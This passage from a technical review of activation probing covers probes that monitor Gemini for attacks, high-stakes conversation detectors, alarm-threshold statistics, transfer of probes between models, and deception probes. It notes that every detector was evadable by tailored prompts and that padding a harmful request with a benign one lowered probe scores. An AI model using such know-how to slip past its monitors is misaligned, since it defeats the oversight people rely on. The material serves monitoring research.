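Adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 88% to 1.3%. The same design can therefore handle long inputs, and the original probe failed because of what it had learned in training. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training hardware's memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The rolling-mean probe achieved a similar result after training only on short prompts.

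A better pooling rule helped less with attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. The rolling-mean probe missed 26% of these, the plain attention probe 36%, and the probe trained on long prompts 29%. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples listed in the paper were multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly. Every detector they tested, including the language models, was still vulnerable to prompts written to evade it.

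The researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score. AlphaEvolve arrived at rules similar to MultiMax, and its best probe had a weighted error of 2.5%. But that score included some long prompts, which gave this design an advantage over the others trained on short ones.

On 12 public datasets where training and test texts came from the same source, plain attention did slightly better than MultiMax. The new designs therefore help with one distribution shift, the change in length, but are not better probes in general.

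### What a probe costs

Gemini computes its activations anyway, so monitoring adds only the computation for the probe. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this is less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model read the input. Even an attention probe can run with little compute as a conversation grows. For each head, it stores the current weighted average and the sum of the attention weights so far, updates both when a token arrives, and discards the token's activations.

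The probe and the language model can also be combined in a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone (an appendix puts the share at about 3%). A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. A cascade can outperform the more accurate detector because the two make different mistakes. But the exact gain is uncertain, because the error bars overlap and the researchers plotted the curve of possible settings using the test data.

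The findings have informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. This deployment is strong evidence that probing as a method transfers to large language models, at least for detecting a topic or request in the input. Such a detector can work without anyone showing that Gemini uses the concept. In the chess studies, whether the network used a concept was the harder question.

### High-stakes conversations

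An earlier study reached similar conclusions about compute with shorter texts. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples of roughly 20 to 200 words. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and posts about mental health. The attention probe's average AUROC was 0.916, comparable to that of medium-sized language models acting as monitors.

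This probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, according to the paper's formulas. A separate 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. The difference in running time is much smaller. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) measured how long Llama-3.2-3B took to process a short prompt and produce one token. It took 26 milliseconds alone, 30 with a simple probe, 40 with their largest probe, and 123 when an 8-billion-parameter guard model checked the prompt first.

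Unlike the truth probes, the high-stakes probes have no objective fact to detect. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly reproduce its labelling habits, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels. Individual words could mislead the attention probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed "emergency". Putting a harmful request after a request for a holiday itinerary could lower the score the probe gave, a small-scale case of dilution.

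McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test sources clearly improved their probes. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model.

### No pooling rule wins everywhere

In the high-stakes study, probes that combined tokens using attention, a similar weighted average or a plain average worked best, while probes that used only the last token did consistently poorly. The last token did better in two other studies. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes for rule violations on texts under 512 tokens. The last token had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the maximum and 0.85 for the average. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored companies' texts for three themes. The last token was best for environmental content, and the maximum was best for social and governance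 content.

Learned attention has also had mixed results. It gave the strongest safety probe in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), but did worse than a plain average in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), especially on long replies. The second paper suggests that when positive examples are rare, the probe has too little data to learn which tokens matter.

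Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Meyoyan and Del Corro instead train the probe to combine the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers. The table shows F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for detecting toxic prompts with Llama-3.2-3B.

| Way of combining tokens and layers | Trained on similar prompts | Trained on a different dataset | Trainable parameters |
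|---|---|---|---|
| Average or maximum | 73.5 | 53.3 | 3,000 |
| One learned weight per token and layer | 80.5 | 64.8 | 100,000 |
| Several attention heads | 84.5 | 72.9 | 35 million |

Two other models, with 20 and 30 billion parameters, gave the same ranking on similar prompts. For toxic prompts, the learned weights were spread over layers 17 to 28, so a probe on any single layer would probably have missed some of the relevant information. Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to choosing where to read, but the best probe is also more than 10,000 times as large as the simplest, so it could be doing more of the computation itself. They did not test a probe of equal size without the learned choice of where to read, and they did not test long documents.

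### When one input in 10,000 is an attack

A monitor's alarms are useful only if enough of them are correct. The share that are correct, called precision, depends on the base rate π, the share of inputs that are really positive:

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

A probe that detects 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half attacks. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, its precision is 0.94%. A million inputs would then contain 100 attacks, and the probe would catch 95 of them but also flag 9,999 harmless inputs.

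Balanced test sets, like those for AlphaZero's yes/no concepts and the image probes, don't show this problem. They are reasonable for testing whether a network encodes a concept, because nobody has to investigate each position a chess probe flags. AUROC doesn't show the problem either, because it doesn't depend on the share of positives. With 100 negative examples, as in the image tests, a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 1%, so such a test cannot measure the much lower rates a monitor needs.

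The base rate can also change which detector is preferable. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, a combination of detectors had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of one rival. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the combination's precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for the rival.

The best high-stakes probe had a good AUROC but detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter. However, their cascade sends the language model the inputs with probe scores closest to the median. These are the doubtful cases in a balanced test set, but if one input in 10,000 is positive, they are ordinary harmless inputs. The researchers acknowledge that a deployed system would look very different.

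When attacks are rare, it works better for the probe to pass only the inputs it flags to the language model. In the example above, the language model would check about 10,000 of the million inputs. If the language model had a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would flag about 90 attacks and 100 harmless inputs, for a precision of 47%. The real figure would probably be lower, because inputs that the probe misclassifies may also be harder for the language model to classify.

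Kramár and colleagues took base rates into account by weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack then counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. Their test set had 33,132 short harmless prompts but only 812 long ones. Even a probe with no false alarms on those 812 prompts could have a true false alarm rate of almost 0.4%.

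Setting the threshold takes data too. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many independent negative examples a researcher needs to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate stays below a limit α:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

For a limit of 5%, m is 59. For a limit of one false alarm in 10,000, m is about 30,000. The examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs the monitor will see. Gao also retested the high-stakes data with a monitor that combined activations with text features. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it detected only 64% of high-stakes cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt 40% of harmless tasks.

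## Moving probes between models and architectures

When a developer replaces a language model, the probes that monitored the old one may stop working. Probes transfer most easily to a successor trained from the old model's weights, because the two models' activations start out in the same coordinates. Moving probes between separately trained models requires a map between their activations, which a researcher can fit by running the same inputs through both. If two networks have no inputs in common, as with a language model and an agent that pushes boxes around a grid, the researcher can reuse only the probing method and has to fit new probes.

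### Successors trained from the same weights

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on examples from its larger R1 model. The training prompts came from XSTest, where safe requests also contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?"

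In the successor models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. Geometry explains much of this stability, because after a rotation by an angle θ, the old direction still captures a share cos θ of the distance between the two averages, which is 87% at 30 degrees. If the scores are normally distributed and their spread doesn't change, a 30-degree rotation would lower an AUROC of 0.95 only to 0.92.

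A probe can transfer to another model and still detect the wrong concept. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful.

Other kinds of training can lower probe scores more. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of that loss, with a final score of 0.792. How well a probe holds up during training also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict a model's benchmark performance later in training. One design, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while another dropped from 0.67 to 0.56.

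Each of these frozen probes was used only on models from the same lineage. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which directions for detecting hidden bad behaviour worked across models fine-tuned from the same base model, but not across different base models.

### Carrying a direction through a linear map

Suppose network B stores the same two quantities as network A, but rotated by a quarter turn, so when A's activations are (a₁, a₂), B's are (−a₂, a₁). A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs a₁ in A and −a₂ in B. To get a₁ from B, the probe needs weights (0, 1), which anyone who knows the rotation can calculate without labelled examples.

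Training runs of the same network can differ in behaviour, as AlphaZero's did in the Ruy Lopez, but much of the difference in their activations may be a change of coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Csiszárik and colleagues of convolutional networks trained from different random starts. In the later layers, a rotation aligned the networks as accurately as a general linear map did. The experiment mapped activations rather than a labelled probe, but the same map can be used to transfer a probe.

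In general, a researcher fits a matrix W and a constant c so that W h_B + c predicts A's activations from B's activations h_B on the same input. Putting the prediction into A's probe gives

w · (W h_B + c) + b = (Wᵀw) · h_B + (w · c + b)

The result is an ordinary linear probe for B, with weights Wᵀw. A steering vector, which a researcher adds to the activations to change the output, must go through the map from A to B instead. If the map is a rotation, both methods give the same direction, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. Otherwise the two directions can differ, much as the best detector for a plaster on the skin differed from the change that a plaster causes.

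The map needs paired activations but no labels. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 neutral sentences, taking the activations at the last token. Moving a probe from Qwen3-4B to Llama 3.1 8B involves matrices of these sizes:

| Quantity | Shape |
|---|---|
| Qwen's activations on the sentences | 600 × 2,560 |
| Llama's activations on the sentences | 600 × 4,096 |
| Map R from Qwen to Llama | 4,096 × 2,560 |
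| Qwen probe w | 2,560 × 1 |
| Llama probe Rw | 4,096 × 1 |

The map has over 10 million entries, too many for 600 pairs to determine. Without constraints, infinitely many maps could fit every pair exactly, just as a probe could separate 100 images along infinitely many directions. Alpman and Altun therefore allow only a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles within the space the sentences span. That space has at most 599 dimensions, and the map discards any part of the probe that lies outside it.

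### Measuring whether the map works

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fitted linear maps between many pairs of image models, including convolutional networks and transformers. They used the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, though about a fifth of them would have been enough. One of their measures was the map's r² in predicting one model's activations from the other's, which exceeded 0.6 for many pairs. The other passes the mapped activations to the second model's own classifier:

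retained accuracy = accuracy with mapped activations / the second model's normal accuracy

Many pairs of models retained most of the probe's accuracy. Some transformers retained more than 100% of it, so this measure reflects both how good the first model is and how similar the two are. Mapping to a higher-dimensional space worked less well.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined language models in a similar way. They ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations, and used the later layers of a second model to finish the prediction. Both models came from the same family and shared training data and a tokenizer, so every token gave a pair of activations. They fitted the maps on 180,000 web texts. When GPT-2 small fed into GPT-2 medium, the prediction error was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model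 alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The medium model's later layers could use the mapped activations but could not make up for what was missing from them.

A map that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't necessarily transfer better. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) mapped between language models trained separately on different languages, then used the mapped activations to find matching sentences. The first result was correct 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% with a rotation. More flexible maps had lower reconstruction errors (0.44 and 0.46, against 0.69 for the rotation) but found fewer matches. Alpman and Altun found the same with probes, even when they fitted the flexible maps on up to 20,000 sentences. Those maps shrink some directions more than others, which reduces the average error but can distort the direction the probe needs.

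### Another language model

Chen and colleagues moved trained probes between two small models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller model and applied to mapped activations from the larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. When they moved sparse autoencoder features instead and left the probe unchanged, the results were poor for computer code and language identification. Retraining the probe on the same features fixed this.

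Steering vectors gave more uneven results. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B answered English prompts in another language when steered with its own vector or with one mapped from Gemma 2 2B.

| Target language | Gemma 2 9B's own vector | Vector from Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Transfer worked better for languages that are common in the web text used to fit the map, so the paired data needs to cover the concept, though it doesn't need labels. The French row shows that the target model's own vector isn't always a good baseline.

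Alpman and Altun moved probes between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, testing all 30 ordered pairs. Their best probes were differences of averages, like the Pattern-CAV. The table compares typical AUROCs for transferred probes with those for probes of the same type fitted on the target model.

| What the probe predicts | Transferred | Fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|
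| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Difficulty of maths problems | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Truth of statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Whether the model will change its answer to suit the user | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Logistic probes often transferred less well, even though some were more accurate on their original model. Alpman and Altun first suspected that these probes relied on directions outside the space spanned by the 600 sentences, but restricting the probes to that space helped on TruthfulQA and hurt on two other tasks. A better explanation is that logistic probes give large weights to directions along which the activations barely vary, and these weights don't carry over to the new model.

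The last row of the table has a further problem because, unlike whether a request is unsafe, whether a model will give in to a user depends on the model. On prompts where the user pushed for a different answer, the models often differed in when they gave in, and these differences accounted for nearly all of the transferred probes' loss. Even a perfect map could not fix that, because the source probe has learned to predict another model's behaviour. Deception probes could have the same problem if their labels depend on what a particular model believes.

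Transferred probes for hidden malicious instructions scored only 0.72–0.76 on documents of about 4,000 tokens. The map was probably not the cause, since probes fitted on the target model's short prompts scored 0.77. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.84.

The practical gain from transferring a probe is smaller than the AUROCs suggest. A transferred probe did about as well as one trained directly on the target model with 4 or fewer labelled examples for XSTest, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for the maths problems. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe whenever the labelled texts are still available. Transfer is mainly useful when the developer has deleted the texts or can't share them. The developer would still need harmless inputs from the new setting to choose an alarm threshold.

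### Recurrent language models

One of Alpman and Altun's models, Qwen3.5-9B, combines attention with recurrent layers, so they moved some of their trained probes between partly different architectures. An earlier paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), tested two models without standard attention, RWKV and the state-space model Mamba, but retrained the probes. Both models carry information forward in a state of fixed size, while a transformer can attend to every earlier token.

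They fine-tuned Mamba and a transformer trained on similar data to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob. The table gives average AUROCs for the correct answer over 11 tasks.

| Type of probe | Mamba (2.8 billion parameters) | Transformer (3 billion) |
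|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The method clearly works on Mamba, but its small advantage over the transformer means little because the comparison covers only one model of each kind. The paper's summary reports a much larger gap for another type of logistic probe, 0.76 for Mamba against 0.52 for the transformer. The 0.52 looks like a misprint, because the transformer's results on the individual tasks average 0.71. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes performed close to chance in both models.

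Paulo and colleagues' design resembles Jayabahu's allies and rivals setup, where probes trained on honest answers inverted at late layers. Paulo and colleagues' probes did not invert, perhaps because they report results from the earliest layer at which the probes were informative.

The state of a recurrent model is also a new place to look for concepts. Paulo and colleagues changed Mamba's and RWKV's answers by adding vectors to the state, but they probed only the ordinary activations and did not trace how the models compute their answers. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studies how Mamba does this for one grammatical task.

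### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search or model of the rules. The agent has three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times ("ticks") before every move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares.

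Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts on each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". Both concepts depend on the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could label positions only after the agent had finished the level. A linear probe that read only a square's 32 numbers, with 160 weights in all, far outperformed the same kind of probe on the raw board. The raw-board probe was easy to beat because it saw only what was on that square, but a version that also saw the eight surrounding squares still did much worse than the probe on the 32 numbers.

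The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so simply disrupting the agent would not have been enough.

| Layer | Agent takes the long route | With random directions | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random directions |
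|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers repeated the method, with new probes, on agents of other shapes and on a 24-block convolutional network with no recurrence. They again found representations of the plan, but in different layers. In the original agent, all three layers represented the plan about equally well. In an agent with nine layers and one tick, clear representations appeared only from layer 6 onwards. In the convolutional network, probes for box moves were best around layer 10 and those for the agent's own moves around layer 16, yet interventions worked very well at the first layer. The layer where probes are most accurate is therefore not always the layer where interventions have the most effect.

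### When "which layer" becomes "which step"

The Sokoban agent runs the same layers repeatedly, so a researcher can track a concept over time as well as across layers. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves before acting, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its eventual route improved over those ticks, as one would expect if the agent were refining a plan. However, Bush and colleagues trained the main probes only on the last tick of each set of three, so a low score on another tick could also mean that the agent represents the plan slightly differently there. Comparing scores only on the last tick of each set would avoid this problem.

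The same question arises for graph networks, whose input is a set of points joined by links. At each step, the network updates every point's activations using those of its neighbours. In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) studied a graph network that sorts the signals in a neutrino detector by the type of particle that caused them. They trained new linear probes on the activations after each of the network's five steps. Probes for particles that leave tracks had nearly stopped improving by the second step, so most of the useful information came from nearby points.

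These concepts were groups of categories that the network had learned to predict, so it would be surprising if probes couldn't find them. Comparing the probes with a measure of clustering is more informative. For the rarest particle type, the probes never got worse from one step to the next, although the points of that type formed less distinct clusters over the steps. The cluster scores are weak evidence because they were all close to zero. But a linear probe needs only one useful direction, which a measure of clustering can miss.

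Some language models also compute in repeated steps. Looped models run the same layers several times before producing a token, and diffusion language models revise a whole passage over many steps. Fitting a new probe at each step shows when a concept becomes readable. Applying one frozen probe at every step also tests whether the model keeps representing the concept in the same way. In a diffusion model, the text also changes between steps, so a probe for a property of the finished text may be predicting what the model will write, as the Sokoban probes predict what the agent will do.

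### From words to pictures

Moayeri and colleagues moved concept vectors from text to image models. OpenAI's CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar activations. Moayeri and colleagues mapped an ordinary image model's activations to those of CLIP's image network, then compared the mapped activations with CLIP's text activations for a phrase such as "red food". The phrase replaces the pictures that a researcher normally needs to build a CAV.

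In a test with 28 labelled attributes, the average AUROC was 0.80. The method worked best for parts of objects and worst for colours. Most models were barely better than guessing at recognising digits, a skill that would have been of little use for classifying ImageNet photographs. The method can also run in reverse. When a language model turned the directions for ImageNet classes into single words, people judged over 92% of the words relevant. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe the features behind an image classifier's decision.

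The linear map in these studies connects two image models. CLIP had already learned the harder step, matching images to text, from a huge number of captioned pictures. Moving a probe from a chess engine to a language model would need something similar, such as positions paired with written descriptions. The language model would also need to represent those positions well enough for a linear map to work.

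### Do capable models converge?

These results bear on the idea that capable models come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in 2024. Chen and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which good models learn the same representations, from a weaker one, in which models share many features. They consider the strong form unlikely.

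Several of the studies support the weaker form. Moayeri and colleagues found that in many pairs of image models, the main directions of variation corresponded almost one to one and in the same order. This did not hold among ordinary vision transformers. All their models except CLIP had learned from the same images, and Chen and colleagues' models also shared training data. The shared data could explain the similarities even if capable models do not converge in general. The match between single-language models is better evidence because they learned from different texts, although people wrote those texts about much the same world.

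One objection is that overall similarity reveals little about any particular concept. A map can reproduce most of the variation in a model's activations and still lose the direction a probe needs, as the flexible maps did. Another objection is that equally good models can differ in what is easy to read from them, as TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 did when researchers swapped their readout rules. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* also points to earlier work on how word maps between languages can fail when the two spaces have different shapes.

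If the weaker form is right, researchers can expect simple maps to exist for many concepts, especially those that depend only on the input, but they would still have to fit each one. Convergence also wouldn't show that a model uses the concept, or that the original probe had found the right concept. If two models have learned the same association between alarming words and harmful requests, an accurate map will carry the probe's false positives from one to the other.

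## The assumptions behind probing, compared across the cases

The same probing procedure can work on a chess network and fail on a language model because it relies on six assumptions, and systems differ in how well they satisfy them:

- *Label:* people or software can label the concept reliably.
- *Encoding:* the network encodes the concept in the same way across inputs.
- *Position:* the researcher knows which activations to read.
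- *Linearity:* a linear probe is enough to read the concept.
- *Use:* a high probe score indicates that the network uses the concept.
- *Data:* the test examples resemble those the probe will meet in use.

In the table, "mixed" means that an assumption held in some experiments and failed in others, and "untested" means that no experiment tested it on its own. The OthelloGPT row covers only probes for the board state, run on the network trained on random games.

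| Case | Label | Encoding | Position | Linearity | Use | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Mixed | Untested | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Later chess networks | Mixed | Untested | Met | Mixed | Mixed | Broken |
| Hex and Go agents | Mixed | Broken | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Image classifiers | Met | Broken | Met | Mixed | Broken | Broken |
| Tabular models | Mixed | Untested | Broken | Mixed | Untested | Broken |
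| OthelloGPT | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Truth and deception probes | Broken | Untested | Mixed | Met | Mixed | Broken |
| Gemini's monitoring probes | Met | Untested | Broken | Untested | Untested | Broken |
| Probes moved between models | Mixed | Untested | Met | Met | Met | Broken |

The data assumption fails most often. Researchers have rarely tested the encoding assumption, because the test requires inputs on which the network might encode the concept differently, such as a long conversation, and an ordinary held-out set contains none. Even with such inputs, a drop in the probe's score may come from a confounder rather than a change in the encoding.

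### Exact rules and open meanings

How reliable a label is depends mainly on the data. The rules of chess define check, so McGrath and colleagues could have software label every position, but Stockfish's programmers had to decide what counts as a threat. A Go reviewer's comments may not mention an obvious eye. Whether a language model's reply is a lie depends on what the model would otherwise have answered.

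Even an exact label may not be enough to identify what a probe detects, because the label can coincide with something else. In Jayabahu's game, the secret bit is exact, but on ally trials it matches the prescribed answer. Jayabahu also tested probes trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, using inserted replies that stated no value and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished the two instructions.

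Labels coincide in games and pictures too, but researchers can separate them more easily there. A program can generate Hex boards with and without a bridge, and a researcher can paste a horse onto a new background. To separate the truth from the expected answer in a language model, researchers need examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have.

### Fixed grids and growing sequences

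The position assumption depends mainly on the architecture. A probe can read a whole chess position at once, but a language model's input has no fixed length. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe missed nearly every long attack because of a poor pooling rule. Chat formats cause a smaller problem. Jayabahu points out that Llama puts more tokens between the user's message and the reply than Gemma does, so the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each model.

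Even with a fixed board, researchers must choose which layers to probe. Deeper in Stockfish's network, the computation splits into separate pathways depending on how many pieces remain, which is partly why Pálsson and Björnsson stopped at the second layer. Tables also have a grid, but a row's position has no consistent meaning across tables.

The architecture also affects how a network encodes a concept. A convolutional network treats a pattern in nearly the same way wherever it appears, but nothing in its design makes it treat rotated copies alike. This may be why Leela Zero seems to use a separate channel for each direction of a Go ladder. In a transformer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, so the activations at the word "yes" can change as a conversation goes on, as they did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

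### Training and the researcher's choices

Whether a probe's accuracy indicates that the network uses a concept depends largely on how the network was trained. OthelloGPT needs little except the board state to predict legal moves, so a board state that probes could decode clearly was likely to matter to its predictions. Winning at chess depends on many features of unequal value, so concepts that probes decode equally well, such as the bishop pair and the knight pair, can differ in importance.

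Training to predict text rewards learning almost any regularity in writing, so a language model may carry a lot of information that has no bearing on its current answer. Jayabahu's mixed probe read the secret bit perfectly from a version of Gemma trained to deceive rivals, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. In Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger push raised the share of truthful answers to 57% when the bit was set to 1.

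Assuming linearity may be less of a problem in language models than in small game networks. Pálsson and Björnsson expect a small network such as Stockfish's to compress concepts more than a larger one. In language models, deception probes mostly failed on datasets they had not been trained on, but linear probes trained on those datasets usually worked.

Researchers partly control how closely their test data resemble the data a probe will receive in use. Lomasov and colleagues could test their chess probes on shuffled starting positions because they knew which shift they wanted to study. A chatbot developer cannot list everything users will send, but can at least take test data from a different source than the training data. Kramár and colleagues took ordinary training prompts from one Google product and test prompts from another. They also set their alarm thresholds using ordinary prompts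 unrelated to coding, then tested those thresholds on coding prompts.

### Changing one cause at a time

Concept probing of AlphaZero and truth probing of Llama differ in data, architecture, training and the researcher's choices, so comparing them directly cannot show which difference matters. Experiments on board-game networks with a language-model architecture come closer to changing one of these factors at a time.

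| Cause | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's choice | Disc labels, from colour to "mine" and "yours" | OthelloGPT, its games and the linear probe | Accuracy rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6% |
| Architecture | Number of layers, from eight to one | Othello and next-move prediction | Linear probes still read the board |
| Data | Training games, from 20 million random ones to about 112,000 between people | Othello and the architecture | The lowest error of non-linear probes rose from 1.7% to 9.4% |
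| Training | Reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe | The language model and its prompt | Play improved greatly, but AUROCs changed by at most 0.005 |

The change of labels is the cleanest comparison. The data comparison is less clean because the number of games changed along with their source. The tic-tac-toe result shows that behaviour can change greatly while probe scores stay the same, so a stable score is poor evidence that further training did not change a model's behaviour.

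All four comparisons use a small game with exact rules, so they cannot show how much harder probing becomes when a concept has no fixed definition. They also cannot isolate the effect of using a list of moves as input instead of a board, because Karvonen's chess network, which takes moves, and AlphaZero, which takes a board, also learned in different ways.

### The guess inside every method

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they still rely on assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every type of autoencoder has such an assumption built in and tends to miss concepts that don't fit it.

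An autoencoder turns activations x into features z, then uses them to reconstruct x:

z = g(Wᵀx + b), x̂ = Dz + b′

The types differ mainly in the function g, which determines where in activation space a feature can be active. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, JumpReLU also removes small positive ones, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Hindupur and colleagues designed a fourth type, SpaDE, in which each feature has a reference point and is active only for activations near it.

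| Type | Where a feature is active | Guess about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | Within a range of directions | Concepts differ in direction, and all need the same number of features |
| SpaDE | Near a reference point | Concepts lie some distance apart |

They first tested the guesses on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. For a concept that a flat boundary could separate, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had a perfect F1 of 1. For one that it could not, F1 never exceeded 0.5. A feature would score exactly 0.5 if it were active for the right concept and for two others that are equally common, because its precision would be 1/3 and its recall 1:

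F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

SpaDE's best features scored 1 on both concepts. In another test, each cluster varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k worked for all of them.

SpaDE's features also matched single classes best in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in the image model DINOv2. However, its designers built it for the two properties they tested, and they do not claim that it is best in general. Its features can be too specialised, and the tests covered only concepts that exclude one another. Cao and colleagues used eight autoencoders, including SpaDE and a variant of it, to look for illegal moves in OthelloGPT, and a gated autoencoder did best. This fits the argument that no single type of autoencoder suits every network.

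Some concepts may not be single directions. Days of the week, for example, can form a circle in a language model's activations. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), an autoencoder can represent such a shape with a group of directions that together contain it, or with points spread along it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their search for new chess concepts could find only sparse linear vectors.

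A linear probe relies on the same assumption as a ReLU feature, but the probe's labels provide a way to check it. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note, if the activations contain no linear information about a concept, the probe will have poor accuracy, so the failure is easy to detect. An autoencoder can miss a concept without any such sign.

### Concepts that change as a text goes on

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, apply the argument to the order of words. Standard autoencoders add a separate sparsity penalty for every token. In terms of probability, this amounts to assuming that

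P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

where z_t are the features at token t, and each factor is the same function. The concepts at one token would then reveal nothing about those at the next, and later tokens would need no more features than earlier ones.

Lubana and colleagues found otherwise in two language models. The activations varied in more dimensions at later tokens, and the activations at the 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a given token's activations. Some of this is automatic, because 500 vectors span up to 500 dimensions, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions that would account for only about 12% of the variance of an unrelated vector.

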